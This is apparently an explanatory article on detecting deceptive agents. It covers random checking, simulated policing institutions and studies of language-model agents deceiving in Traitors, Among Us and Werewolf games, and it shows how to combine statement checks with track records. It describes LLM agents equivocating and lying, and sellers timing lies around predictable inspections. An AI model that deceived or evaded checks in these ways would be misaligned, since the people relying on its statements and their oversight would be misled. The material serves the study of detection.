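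This result changed when agents made honest mistakes. A tit-for-tat agent responds to every accidental defection by defecting, which can end cooperation between two honest agents. An agent that checks less often misses some of these accidents, so reduced checking helped even in coordination games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helped most when agents made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of moves.

The researchers fixed both the trust threshold and the checking rate, and an agent that lost trust could never regain it. They suggest that more complex deceivers might force agents to wait longer before trusting and to check more often afterwards.

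### The delay that random checks add

If a buyer can detect lies only by checking orders, and it checks 20% of them at random, the first lie it catches is on average the fifth it is told. This average is the reciprocal of the checking rate.

| Share of orders checked | Average lies up to the first one seen | Lies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
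| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |

If the seller lies in 10% of rounds and the buyer checks 20% of the seller's statements, the buyer catches the first lie after an average of 50 rounds. If the buyer needs two failed checks to rule out honest error, detection takes an average of 100 rounds, in which the seller tells about ten lies.

The checks must be unpredictable, because a seller that knows the buyer inspects every fifth order can lie on the other four. The buyer can also vary the rate with the size of the order, checking every large order and only a few small ones, which keeps a seller from saving a lie for the most valuable sale.

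### Institutions that investigate case by case

Buyers can also leave the checking to specialists. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated this in a public goods game. Each player can put 1 point into a common pool, and the game triples the total and divides it equally among everyone who takes part. A defector puts in nothing and still takes a share. A deceiver does the same but pretends to contribute, so the ordinary punishers leave it alone. The pool represents shared knowledge, and the deceiver's pretended contribution represents false information.

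The simulations compared six arrangements, using 100 agents. All agents started as defectors and could copy more successful strategies or stay out of the game. Central punishers pay for enforcement in advance, while individual punishers penalize particular offenders after each game. Investigators look for deceivers. The table shows the average outcome when agents always copied the better strategy, excluding agents that stayed out of the game.

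| Arrangement | Cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers | 99% | 0% |
| Both kinds of punisher, with deceivers | 20% | 62% |
| Central punishers and separate investigators | 19% | 59% |
| Individual punishers and separate investigators | 20% | 60% |
| Central punishers that also investigate | 13% | 60% |
| Individual punishers that also investigate | 77% | 16% |

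Only the last arrangement restored cooperation, and only when agents reliably copied more successful ones. When they copied less reliably, it produced 28% cooperators and 49% free-riders. The results varied widely between runs.

Even where policing worked, it occupied most of the population. About 74% of agents punished and investigated, and fewer than 3% were ordinary cooperators. In a market, nearly every honest buyer would also be an inspector.

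The model also doesn't represent how investigators recognise a lie. It sets deceivers' risk of getting caught at 50% and includes the result in everyone's payoffs. When Sarkadi and colleagues gave deceivers maximum communicative skill, deception took over even under the last arrangement. The simulations therefore support case-by-case investigation only if investigators can detect lies reasonably well.

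### How well language-model agents detect lies

Several researchers have tested deception detection among language-model agents in social deduction games. In these games, as in Avalon, every player knows that someone is hiding their role, so players have more reason to be suspicious than a buyer in an ordinary market.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) used groups of ten agents, three of them traitors who knew one another. Each night the traitors eliminated a loyal player, and each day the survivors talked and voted someone out. Every agent in a game ran on the same model, and each model played ten games.

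| Model | Loyal players' votes that hit a traitor | Traitors that survived |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

A loyal player voting at random in the first round would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time, since three of the other eight players are traitors. The GPT-4o agents did much worse. Curvo concludes that the more advanced model was better at deceiving and also more easily deceived. But GPT-4o played both sides, so the results cannot show whether its traitors lied well or its loyal players detected lies poorly. Curvo presents the runs as a proof of concept, and all three models date from 2024.

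In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2. Groups of four to eight players had to complete tasks while one or more impostors tried to eliminate them. The impostors won more often, but groups that voted out more players were more likely to beat them. Talking more made almost no difference.

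Another language model sorted the agents' deceptive statements by type. About 91% were equivocations, meaning vague or evasive statements that were technically true, and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Nearly all such statements would pass a buyer's check of whether announcements are true, and they would count as honest rounds in a record. Milkowski and Weninger caution that training can make a model vague without any intention to mislead. Their study measured votes and wins, but not how accurately agents recognised individual lies.

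*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured how well players detected deceptive statements in 100 games of Werewolf. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but only 52% of all their judgements were correct.

Speakers had labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so a player that flagged statements at random would have been right almost as often as the first figure indicates. Together, these figures imply that players flagged about 50% of deceptive statements and 45% of honest ones. Players flagged the honest seer and doctor, two roles with special powers, about as often as they flagged the werewolves.

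The labels are also doubtful. Ordinary villagers labeled about 71% of their own statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 7,320 statements in the abstract and 324 in the results.

Outside observers may also find it hard to tell when language-model agents are being deceptive. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a detector given transcripts of the game Mafia identified the mafia members less accurately in 35 games played by language-model agents than in games played by people.

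### False alarms from statements and from records

Wald's test may wrongly exclude up to 5% of honest sellers, but it stops once it reaches a decision. A buyer that checks every announcement risks another mistake each time. If its method flags 1% of honest announcements, about 63% of honest sellers will receive at least one false flag within 100 rounds.

The CUSUM test also runs continuously. With a threshold of 19, it wrongly excluded an honest seller after about 160 rounds on average, and it needed at least two lies to catch a deceiver. A buyer who flags statements more than three standard deviations from its predictions could catch the first lie with fewer false alarms, if the predictions are good and their errors follow a normal distribution. The players in Werewolf flagged nearly half of honest statements, so excluding sellers after one flag from them would exclude many honest ones.

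These comparisons combine results from very different settings, and none of the experiments tested both kinds of method on the same agents. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, judged that the field still lacked a comprehensive framework for characterising deceptive agents.

### Combining a statement with the record

Some researchers already give agents both kinds of evidence. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 20 language-model agents could see how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions, and use this to judge new declarations. Agarwal and colleagues combined the two with a formula:

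new suspicion = 0.7 × suspicion of the latest statement + 0.3 × previous suspicion

If an agent's previous suspicion is 0.2 and it scores a new statement 0.9, its suspicion rises to 0.69. If the next statement seems honest and scores 0.2, suspicion falls to 0.35. These weights make suspicion react quickly, but it never holds more information than about two equally weighted statements would provide.

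Bayes' rule makes better use of a long record by combining it with the statement check. The trust value gives the odds that the next announcement is false, and the result of the check changes those odds. If a check flags 80% of false announcements and 4% of true ones, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.04, or 20.

| Trust value before the announcement | Chance it is false if flagged | Chance it is false if not flagged |
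|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 8% |

The buyer should therefore respond to the same flag in different ways, perhaps by refusing the order from the last seller and inspecting the batch from the second.

Flags can also show the buyer where to spend money on inspections. Suppose the seller's trust value is 0.95, a good order gains 1, a bad one loses 10, and measuring a batch before payment costs 0.3. The buyer's average gain per order is then:

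| What the buyer inspects | Average gain per order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| 8% of orders, chosen at random | 0.47 |
| Every order | 0.65 |
| Only flagged orders, also about 8% | 0.83 |

The benefit depends on how good the flags are, and the table leaves out the cost of producing them. With flags as poor as those in the Werewolf games, the buyer would inspect 45% of orders and gain 0.56 on average, which is less than it would gain by inspecting every order.

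Inspecting only flagged orders can also distort the record. About half of the flagged announcements from this seller are false, so if the buyer records only the orders it inspects, the trust value will fall towards 0.5, although the seller is honest 95% of the time. If the buyer counts every uninspected order as honest, it will miss the false announcements that were not flagged. It can avoid both errors by also inspecting a few unflagged orders at random and giving each more weight, to represent the unflagged orders it did not inspect.
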